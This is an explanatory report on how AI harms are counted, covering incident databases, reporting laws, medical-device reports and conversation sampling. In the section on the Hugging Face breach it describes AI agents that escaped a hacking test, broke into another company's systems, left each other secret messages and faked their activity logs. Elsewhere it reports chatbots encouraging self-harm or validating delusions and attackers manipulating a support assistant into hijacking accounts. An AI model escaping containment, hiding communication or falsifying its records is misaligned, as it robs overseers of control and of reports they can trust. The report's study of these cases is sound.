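Companies that sell shares in the United States must tell investors about their material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues used these disclosures to check whether companies had warned of the harms recorded in the databases. Of the 9,001 incidents, 1,901 involved a company with suitable filings both before and after the event. Language models sorted the incidents and the companies' warnings into the same 24 types of risk so the researchers could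 match them.

In half of the 1,901 incidents (950), the company had not disclosed that type of risk beforehand and did not do so in its next filing. Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67 per cent of system failures but only 2 per cent of harms to society, such as disinformation. They reported only 33 of the incidents themselves, so anyone relying on company filings to find AI harms would miss nearly all of the cases that journalists and others had reported.

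The 50 per cent figure depends on how strictly the researchers matched risks to incidents. The undisclosed share fell to 42 per cent when they used seven broad groups instead of 24 types, and to 26 per cent when they counted a warning about any AI harm. A match can also be very loose, as when Microsoft's statement that "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as disclosure for an incident in which its Bing chatbot made things up during long conversations.

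The share of undisclosed incidents fell from 68 per cent in 2022 to 26 per cent in the first half of 2026. This seems to reflect general concern about AI after ChatGPT's release more than lessons from particular harms. Only 6 per cent of first-time disclosures of a risk came within a year after an incident of that type at the same company. The study had to leave out private companies, including OpenAI, which had more incidents than any listed company except Google's owner, Alphabet.

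### Who responds after an incident

In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) examined the 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the AI Incident Database in March 2025. They classified who was harmed and whether the developer and deployer were known, then read the reports on 48 incidents that editors had tagged as having a response.

The database's tag was meant for official responses from the organisations responsible, but only five of the 163 tagged reports (3 per cent) contained official statements that a developer or deployer had volunteered. Many of the rest recorded reactions from victims, campaigners or legislators, and others quoted a company spokesperson answering a journalist. A researcher who counted the tags would have greatly overestimated how often companies take responsibility.

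Knowing who was responsible did not seem to make a response more likely. The same organisation had built and deployed the system in 45 per cent of all incidents, but in only 33 per cent of the 48 that had a response. That is 16 incidents where about 22 would be expected, a difference that could be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that responses were more common when neither the developer nor the deployer was known. These incidents made up 9.4 per cent of the total but 29 per cent of those with a response. Most of the incidents with unknown parties involved deepfakes, and the responses came from people demanding action, because nobody had identified a company that could respond.

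Richards and colleagues consider the database a better record of how society reacts to AI failures than of why systems fail. Its record of reactions is still incomplete, because a company may have compensated a victim privately or issued a statement that an editor did not find.

### What the entries can support

The number of entries depends on who searches for incidents. Two cases of American police officers using licence-plate readers to track women they knew were added within days of each other in September 2026, though one was the Kansas case from 2022, probably because someone had searched for similar stories. Richards and colleagues found the same problem with entries on ShotSpotter, a gunshot-detection system, because a small team of database editors had submitted many of the reports about police technology. One prolific submitter said they stopped looking for further reports on an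 incident when new articles added nothing or time ran out.

Press coverage limits which incidents anyone can find. The collections draw mainly on English-language sources, although the AI Incident Database includes some in other languages, such as a Swiss report in German on a man who used ChatGPT to plan a knife attack. A harm covered only by a local newspaper in Indonesian or Swahili is much less likely to enter the human-edited collections.

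The entries also differ greatly in how well their facts are established. A Californian officer in one of the licence-plate cases had pleaded guilty. In another incident, pupils at a New Jersey high school reportedly circulated AI-generated nude images of their classmates, but police had not recovered any of the images. Each counts as one incident. So does a federal investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal crashes, while some single crashes have their own entries. The number of entries is therefore not a count of proven harms or of victims.

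Incident databases are better suited to discovering new kinds of harm, because one well-documented case can be enough. Entries can also describe how a harm happened in useful detail. In April 2026, hackers took over Instagram accounts by getting Meta's AI support assistant to link the accounts to new email addresses. Another company with a similar assistant could test for the same weakness without knowing how common such attacks are.

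Researchers can also use the databases to set a lower bound on the number of incidents, if they remove duplicates and check the evidence for each case. Richards and colleagues found 41 incidents involving Tesla crashes among those in which large technology companies had harmed their own users. If the entries are distinct and the reports accurate, at least 41 such crashes had occurred by March 2025. Investigators would need to examine each crash to show that the software caused it. To calculate a crash rate, researchers would also need the miles driven and an estimate of how many crashes went unrecorded.

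## Legal duties to report incidents

Public databases depend on someone telling a journalist or publishing a document. The company that runs an AI system often knows more because it has the logs, complaints and internal test results. Reporting laws require companies to give some of this information to a government agency, which can then learn of harms that no victim has made public.

### How a reporting scheme produces evidence

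A report reaches an agency only if someone notices an event, suspects that an AI system contributed to it, decides that it meets the legal threshold and sends the form. Cases drop out at every stage, including detection. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3 per cent of incidents and automated monitors caught the rest, so a company that relied only on its monitors could have missed more than a third.

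Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared reporting schemes in nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation and healthcare. They describe a scheme by seven features:

- its goal
- who sends and who receives the reports
- whether it covers safety, rights or security
- how close to actual harm an event must come
- whether reporting is compulsory
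- whether reporters can stay anonymous
- what happens after a report arrives

Speed is not on their list, though most of the new AI laws set a deadline.

The goal of a reporting scheme influences most of the other choices in its design. People have to feel safe admitting mistakes if the scheme is meant to help an industry learn from its failures, whereas the agency needs names and the power to punish if the scheme is meant to hold companies to account. Wei and Heim found that few schemes attempt both.

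Who has the duty to report matters because people rarely complain to the government. In a European poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a faulty product told the retailer or service provider 81 per cent of the time and a government agency 10 per cent of the time. For a chatbot, the service provider is usually the company that built it, so an agency that relied on users to report problems would miss most of the complaints the company receives.

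A legal duty to report produces more reports to learn from if it also covers incidents that caused little or no harm. In one hospital study, 82 per cent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1 per cent caused major harm, so a law limited to major harm would have collected almost none of them.

### The laws in December 2026

The EU AI Act contains two reporting duties. One, in Article 73, applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. They must report a serious incident within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died and two if the incident has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that the duty begins once a provider finds a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and that the first report can be incomplete.

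Article 73 will probably produce little evidence for some time. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

The amendment did not postpone Article 55, which requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act does not specify a number of days, but a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines, such as five days for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. The AI Office has been able to enforce the duty since August 2026.

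Under both articles, an AI system can lead to a serious incident "directly or indirectly". A suicide that a chatbot contributed to could therefore qualify even if the person had other troubles.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a much narrower trigger. It requires developers of frontier models, meaning those trained with the most computing power, to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. As Sidhu and colleagues set out, the term covers four kinds of event:

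- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour

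A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A suicide after conversations with ChatGPT would normally not fall into any of these categories.

The text of SB 53, in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model "did not materially contribute". It also excludes risks from information that is publicly available in much the same form elsewhere. This second exclusion favours the company when the harm had a backup cause. For example, a chatbot's answer doesn't count if a web search would have supplied the same dangerous instructions.

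New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It adopts California's definition but shortens the deadline to 72 hours, and it applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor might find incidents that a company failed to report.

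| | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Indirect causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 (postponed) | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days | Count |
| EU, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | Count |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | For catastrophic harm, count if the model contributed materially |
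| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | As in California | 72 hours | As in California |

The federal government has no equivalent statute. In October 2026 a White House task force said that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put a senior defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a process. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes voluntary guidance that three federal agencies published the day after Michael's appointment. The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and compromises the limits its operator had set. An event can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company. Near misses have a separate definition and can also be reported. An event doesn't count as a control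 incident if an outside attacker tricked the agent into acting, so investigators have to work out the cause before they can classify it.

### The Hugging Face breach

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its models, including an unreleased one. AI agents running on these models escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to steal the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local (2026), a San Francisco news site.

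The breach came to light through the companies' own work rather than a reporting law. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, stopped it and told the police. It announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* recounts. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day, evidently unaware that its own agents were the attackers. OpenAI found out on 20 July, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials that an internal investigation had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

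OpenAI could have known sooner that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Its technical report, summarised in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), shows that it missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. A legal reporting deadline would not have helped much, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. In another case, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, the company detected it in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. A 72-hour deadline running from detection would have shortened that delay by a few days at most.

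The breach counted as an incident in the OECD's monitor, but California did not require a report. At an August hearing, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53. The agents had plainly escaped OpenAI's control, but nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far from catastrophic. Before passing the bill, lawmakers had narrowed some of its incident categories to require actual harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

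The deception category is the hardest to rule out. Investigators found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. They did this during an evaluation of hacking, which is arguably not the same as one designed to provoke deception. The state would also have had to find that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law is not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach. OpenAI opposed that bill but has since asked California to strengthen SB 53.

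OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office of the breach. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance points out that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe, so its provider had duties under the Act. The legal position is still unsettled, because the Act exempts research, testing and development of models not yet on the market, and MLex (2026) reports disagreement about how this exemption applies when a model escapes from a test and attacks real systems. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that this breach was reportable but that future ones may not be.

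Two other incidents show how much reporting depends on how a company interprets the word "serious". OpenAI's agents had used a German-language website as a message board, and independent researchers said that in May the agents had also targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and looked for security flaws to exploit. OpenAI filed no formal report with the AI Office on either incident, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026). OpenAI says the agents used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm that they had looked for flaws. If OpenAI is right, there may have been nothing serious to report. But the company made that judgment itself, and the AI Office would have had no reason to check it if outsiders had not spoken up.

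The investigations that followed were voluntary and limited. OpenAI gave access to two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, but they could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. Mission Local reports that the two organisations also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, the extent of its security failures, or the effectiveness of its response. Their report could therefore explain much more about the agents' behaviour than about the company's part in the breach.

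*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), by the research organisation GovAI, argues that this limited scope left important questions unanswered, and that a formal report might not have answered them either. EU law does not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers. GovAI recommends making both compulsory for sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It also recommends extending reporting to incidents during training, testing and internal use, and specifying which data developers must keep.

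Regulators have had to use other powers to find out more. The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after deciding that the documents they had volunteered about their agents' break-ins were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (2026), and sued the company in November.

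### Forty years of medical device reports

American medical device makers have had to report problems since the 1980s. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE. A manufacturer generally has 30 days to report that a device may have "caused or contributed to" a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. Under a similar rule, OpenAI could not have avoided reporting just because nobody was injured, although it could still have argued that a recurrence was unlikely to cause such harm.

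Wei and Heim cite an estimate that manufacturers, which are legally required to report, submit 90 per cent of the reports in MAUDE, the FDA's central database for medical device reports. Hundreds of medical devices on the American market now use machine learning, so MAUDE is the closest thing to a long-running test of mandatory reporting for AI.

Reports about medical devices that use AI often do not show whether the AI was at fault. Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, read 429 such reports and judged 108 of them (25 per cent) to be potentially related to the AI. Another 148 (35 per cent) contained too little information to tell. The true share could therefore be as high as 60 per cent, but it could also be below 25 per cent, because the 108 were only potential cases.

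Some kinds of failure are also much easier to report than others. In *More than algorithms* (2023), Lyell, Wang and colleagues examined 266 safety events involving machine-learning devices. Problems with the input data, such as a poor-quality scan, contributed to 82 per cent of them. That share may be high because an operator can see that a scan is blurred, whereas a clear scan in which the software misses a tumour looks like a normal result until the patient falls ill, perhaps years later and at another hospital. It could also mean that algorithms usually work when they get good data. Problems with how people used the device were involved in 7 per cent of the events, but these were about four times as likely to cause harm.

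Filling in the forms more completely would not solve this, because they are designed for devices that break. A report describes one event, one device and usually one patient. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* that this design is poorly suited to the characteristic failures of machine learning, such as a model becoming less accurate as its patients come to differ from those it was trained on. No single case would reveal that decline. If a model's error rate rose from 5 to 8 per cent, each extra mistake would look like the ones it had always made, and a doctor would have no particular reason to report it.

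The AI laws also require companies to report specific events, so they could miss harms spread across many decisions, such as those of a slightly biased hiring model. This is much less of a problem for the crash reports that American regulators require for automated vehicles, because a collision is hard to overlook.

### Penalties and candour

The main argument against mandatory reporting is that it makes companies less honest. As Hoefer points out, a candid report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Those facts can help prevent the next incident, but also help someone suing the company. OpenAI published its account of the missed warning signs in August. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state's lawsuit in November called the attack "entirely foreseeable". Another company's lawyers might well conclude that writing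 less down is safer.

California's fines for failing to report incidents are unlikely to persuade developers to report them, because being sued over an incident could cost an American developer much more than staying quiet about it. Lawmakers cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any developer earning more than $500 million. The EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

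Aviation tries to encourage candour by protecting people who report mistakes. Since 1975, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to report mistakes and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs the system and removes names from the reports, and the regulator generally cannot use them to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports. But only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined a similar scheme set up by the American rail regulator and also run by NASA. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be more willing to take part, since they compete fiercely and already resist sharing technical details. The aviation regulator also runs some of its voluntary programmes with trade unions, which the AI industry mostly lacks.

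Airlines must still report serious accidents, so aviation does not show that voluntary reporting can replace compulsory reporting. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, found that relying on voluntary reports in American healthcare had left incidents unreported and produced data that could not be compared. They recommend compulsory reports for specified incidents, voluntary reports for the rest, a way for the public to report incidents, and an independent board to investigate the most significant cases.

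Some evidence suggests that compulsory reporting also prevents harm. Wei and Heim cite a study which found that American laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by about 10 per cent. The study also found that where a law exempted encrypted data, companies used the exemption to avoid reporting breaches in which the thieves had taken the encryption key as well. Complaints about data breaches fell by about 13 per cent in states that closed this loophole.

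Legislators can make reporting less risky without making it optional. The European Commission states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. California exempts SB 53 reports from public-records requests, and the state's emergency office sends the governor and legislature an anonymised annual summary, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. This protects companies but prevents outside researchers from checking individual cases. GovAI proposes piloting "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly. These arrangements would have to leave victims able to sue, because lawsuits also produce evidence of harm.

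Even a well-designed reporting duty on developers would miss some incidents, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, where the developer can't see what it does. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) therefore want New York to collect reports from the whole chain of companies that supply and deploy AI. They also criticise the RAISE Act for using training resources to define which models it covers, because an agent's autonomy, its tools and the setting it works in may better indicate the harm it could do.

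## Sampling the records of systems in use

Reporting laws cover only events that a company has noticed. The company may store millions of ordinary conversations, which it can search for harm that nobody has complained about. Its staff can't read them all, so they use a sample to estimate how common a problem is.

### Drawing the sample

The first step is to write a definition that two readers would apply in the same way. "Conversations about suicide" is too loose, because it covers a novelist's research and a widow's grief as well as someone's plan to die tonight. The definition also has to specify the unit being counted, such as users or messages. A person in crisis may send hundreds of messages, so the share of users affected can be very different from the share of messages.

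Suppose 15 in every 10,000 conversations qualify. A random sample of 10,000 would contain 15 on average, but chance could easily make it 8 or 23. Estimating the true rate to within about 10 per cent would take roughly 250,000 conversations. At a minute each, reading them would take one person more than two years of work.

Stratified sampling needs fewer readings than simple random sampling for the same precision. Suppose a model scores a million conversations, 1,500 of which qualify, and puts the 10,000 most suspicious in one group. Reviewers read 2,000 of those and find 240 cases, each of which stands for 5. They also read 10,000 of the other 990,000 and find 3 cases, each of which stands for 99. The estimated total is 1,200 plus 297, or about 1,500, and the margin of error is about half that of a random sample of the same size. The margin is still wide because the estimate for the large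 group rests on only 3 cases. If reviewers had happened to find 6 there, the estimated total would have been nearly 1,800. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) describes a system that combines this kind of sampling with labels from a language model, and warns that very unequal weights reduce precision.

### Correcting the classifier's count

Companies often use a language model to label the conversations as well, which removes the limit on sample size but introduces a new source of error. Suppose 10,000 conversations include 15 real cases, and the model finds 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the other conversations. On average, it flags 13.5 real cases and about 50 false ones. The total of about 63 is more than four times the true number, and only 21 per cent of the flagged conversations are real cases.

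Analysts can correct the count with the Rogan–Gladen formula, which dates from 1978 and which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to language models:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Here that is (0.634% − 0.5%) / (90% − 0.5%), or 0.15 per cent, which is the 15 in 10,000 we started with.

The formula works only if the error rates are right. With the same 63 flags, assuming a false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent gives an estimate of 26 cases in 10,000, while assuming 0.6 per cent gives 4. To measure the false-alarm rate to within 0.1 percentage points, reviewers would have to check about 19,000 conversations that don't qualify.

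False alarms can also hide a real trend or create a false one. The table shows how the number of real cases and the false-alarm rate affect the raw count.

| Real cases per 10,000 | False-alarm rate | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.5% | 13.5 | 49.9 | 63 |
| 20 | 0.5% | 18 | 49.9 | 68 |
| 15 | 0.6% | 13.5 | 59.9 | 73 |
| 10 | 0.6% | 9 | 59.9 | 69 |

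A one-third rise in real cases adds about 5 flags, while a rise of 0.1 percentage points in the false-alarm rate adds 10. In the last row, the count goes up even though real cases have fallen by a third. A new version of the classifier could raise the false-alarm rate this much, as could a popular film about suicide that many users want to discuss. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* suggests applying the correction once the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, and in this example the rate is nearly four fifths of the measured prevalence.

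Having people check a sample of the flagged conversations takes less work. If reviewers read 400 of them and found that 21 per cent were real cases, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points, which puts the real flagged cases at between 11 and 16 per 10,000 conversations. Only the number of cases the classifier missed would still be unknown.

Corrections this large occur in practice. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) used a language model to look for signs of vulnerability in 2,977 British police logs. The model flagged substance misuse in 12.8 per cent of the logs, and an adjustment based on human review cut the estimate to 5.0 per cent. Over-flagging seems to be common when language models look for harmful text. In tests on single sentences, *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) found that models rarely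 missed a harmful sentence, but often fewer than 30 per cent of the sentences they flagged were harmful.

A classifier that flags too little is harder to correct. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that in one batch of conversations with AI agents that handle transactions, an automated judge found no defects and human reviewers confirmed 23. When the flagged rate is zero, the formula gives an answer of zero or less, so people have to read unflagged conversations to find the defects the classifier missed.

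### OpenAI's weekly figures

The best-known estimates of this kind are in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on 27 October 2025.

| What OpenAI looked for | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Signs of suicidal planning, thoughts or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
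| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07 per cent is about 560,000 people and 0.15 per cent about 1.2 million. OpenAI says the three groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. The two suicide figures use different definitions. The figure for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts, so dividing one by the other wouldn't show how many such messages an affected user sends.

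OpenAI wrote detailed guides to each category and had outside mental health experts review them. It acknowledges that its detection system has to tolerate some false positives to catch enough real cases, and compares this to testing for a rare disease. But it did not publish the sample size, the classifier's error rates or a margin of error, or say whether it had corrected the percentages for false positives. If 0.07 per cent is a raw count from a classifier that finds 90 per cent of cases and wrongly flags 0.05 per cent of other users, the true figure is about 0.02 per cent, or 180,000 people. If the classifier has no false positives but misses half the cases, the true figure is 0.14 per cent, or 1.1 million.

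Even an exact figure would count users who show signs of distress, whether or not ChatGPT had harmed them, and would cover only one week. The yearly number could be anywhere from about the same as the weekly one, if the same people appear every week, to 52 times as large, if each week's users are all new. OpenAI did not publish the overlap between weeks, so any yearly estimate, including the one in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, has to assume it.

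OpenAI also estimated that an update to GPT-5 had reduced unsatisfactory replies in real use by 65 per cent in conversations about psychosis, mania or suicide, and by about 80 per cent in those involving emotional reliance. These figures rate the chatbot's replies against OpenAI's own guidelines. Clinicians who rated replies for the company agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, so what counts as a good reply is somewhat uncertain. Reducing unsatisfactory replies probably reduces harm, but nobody has shown by how much.

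OpenAI warned that later measurements might not be comparable, and it does not appear to have published a newer estimate for the same three categories. Its first report on teenagers, in October 2026, measures their exposure to ChatGPT. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports that teenagers use it for less than 15 minutes a day on average, and that fewer than 2 per cent use it for more than three hours without a break. A few teenagers could still be using it very heavily despite the low average, and they may be the ones at most risk.

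OpenAI also reported that nearly half of teenagers paused or ended the chat within five minutes of a reminder to take a break, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026). The company presents this as evidence that its safeguards work. But some of those chats would have ended within five minutes anyway, so the figure means little without a comparison with similar chats that had no reminder.

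### Anthropic's study of undermined judgement

Anthropic has published much more about its method. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with its Claude chatbot from one week in December 2025. They looked for three ways in which a conversation could undermine a user's judgement:

- the user may come to believe something false, for example because Claude confirms a persecution delusion
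- the user hands over moral judgements, such as whether a partner is a bad person
- the user hands over personal decisions, such as what to write to that partner

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest for each type of risk on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". If it rated the risk moderate or severe, it also checked for signs that the user's judgement had actually suffered, such as regret about sending a message Claude had written.

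The most common severe risk was of false belief, which appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 of these. About 1 conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of at least one of the three types, compared with fewer than 1 per cent of those about software, which made up about 40 per cent of use. An overall average therefore depends heavily on how much of a product's use is about software.

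Signs of actual harm to judgement were rarer. Users had apparently adopted a false belief in 0.048 per cent of conversations and acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. Sharma and colleagues consider these figures likely lower bounds, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so. But false alarms would inflate the figures. If the classifier wrongly found an adopted false belief in 0.02 per cent of all conversations, those errors would make up about two fifths of the reported cases. The published confidence interval of 0.045 to 0.052 per cent covers only sampling error, which is tiny with 1.5 million conversations, and not classification errors.

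Anthropic tested its classifiers against human ratings. The screening step kept almost 90 per cent of the conversations with a moderate or severe rating, and more than 95 per cent of Opus's ratings were within one level of the human rating. The second test is lenient for a study whose main results concern the top level. If there were five truly moderate conversations for every severe one, and the model rated a tenth of the moderate ones as severe, the severe count would be 50 per cent too high, but every one of those errors would still be within one level. Sharma and colleagues advise against treating the rates as precise.

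The researchers looked for a trend by applying the same classifiers to more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Moderate and severe risks became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released two new models. The researchers do not attribute the increase to the models, partly because the rise was gradual. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or the people who leave ratings may have changed. A shift towards personal topics can't fully explain the increase, since the rates also rose within those topics.

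Conversations that Opus flagged as risky received more thumbs up than average, as did conversations in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were below average only when users had acted against their values or accepted moral judgements that weren't their own. A company that relied on ratings or complaints to find harm would therefore tend to miss users who had been misled without knowing it.

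### Donated chat logs

Researchers outside AI companies can ask people to share their own conversations. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm, or whose families did. Some participants responded to a survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support group. Allan Brooks also helped connect the researchers with participants.

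The team read samples of the logs and settled on 28 codes for what users and chatbots wrote, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to have feelings. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then scored each message from 0 to 10 for each code, with the three previous messages as context. A score of 7 was enough for a match on most codes, but the codes about self-harm and violence required a 9.

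On a test set of 560 messages, the model agreed with the majority of human coders with a kappa of 0.57, close to the 0.61 among the humans. It did much worse on some questions, such as whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities, where kappa was only 0.08, hardly better than chance. Because suicide and violence are such sensitive subjects, two researchers read every message that the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged for suicidal thoughts and 82 of the 133 flagged for violent thoughts.

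Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5 per cent of the users' messages, and chatbots implied that they were sentient in 21.2 per cent of theirs. After a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4 per cent of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9 per cent. The paper gives two figures for how often the chatbot encouraged violent thoughts, 17 per cent and 33.3 per cent. The lower figure may be an error, because the chatbot discouraged violence in 16.7 per cent of cases, which rounds to 17.

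These percentages don't measure prevalence among chatbot users, because Moore and colleagues left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions, so all 19 users showed such evidence by design. The study also had no comparison group. Chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas in 37.5 per cent of messages, but judging whether that is unusual would require logs from heavy users who came to no harm. Conversations went on more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest. The romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have been more likely to become romantic.

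Written accounts are easier to collect than logs but contain less information. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) examined 185 reports submitted to the Human Line Project, 95 from people who said they had been harmed and 90 from relatives, friends or others close to them. Pairs of raters with clinical experience found clear descriptions of delusions in 102 reports, and in 50 of those the chatbot had reportedly validated the beliefs. Four reports described a suicide. The raters' agreement about delusions was only moderate (kappa 0.52), possibly because the accounts were brief and did not always describe how firmly the person held the belief.

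The results also depended on who filled in the form. A previous psychiatric diagnosis appeared in 55 per cent of first-hand reports and 9 per cent of those from relatives and friends, whose form had no question about diagnoses. Both studies drew on the Human Line Project, so some people may be in both, and the similar findings are not fully independent. Morrin and colleagues describe their study as an early warning signal that does not show how common such harm is or whether chatbots caused it.

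### What the records leave out

A chat log ends when the user stops typing. It may record a user's plan to leave a job but not whether they left, and a user who stops writing may have recovered, switched to another chatbot or died. The log also can't show what would have happened without the chatbot, which researchers study through randomised trials and other comparisons.

A reader also cannot reliably infer a person's mental state from the text. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* points out that two people can write similar things in very different states, and that the patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say the least. Even an accurate classifier for alarming language will miss those patients.

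OpenAI counted messages and weekly users, and Anthropic rated each conversation in isolation, so both methods could easily miss slow change. Suppose a user has 100 conversations over two months and becomes slightly more convinced of a delusion in each. A sample of 1 conversation in 1,000 would probably include none of them, and a reader who did see one might rate it as mild. Sampling users and reading each person's conversations in order would reveal the drift, but would intrude far more on their privacy.

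*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* proposes asking patients for permission to link their transcripts to their health records, including hospital admissions, medication changes and self-harm. This would supply the missing outcomes but would not fix selection bias, since people who agree to share both kinds of record may differ from those who refuse.

### Privacy and outside checks

Anthropic analysed its 1.5 million conversations with Clio, a tool designed to let staff study usage without reading individual chats. A language model classifies each conversation and writes a short description of the relevant behaviour. Software groups similar descriptions, and a model summarises each group for staff to read, using illustrative phrases instead of exact quotations.

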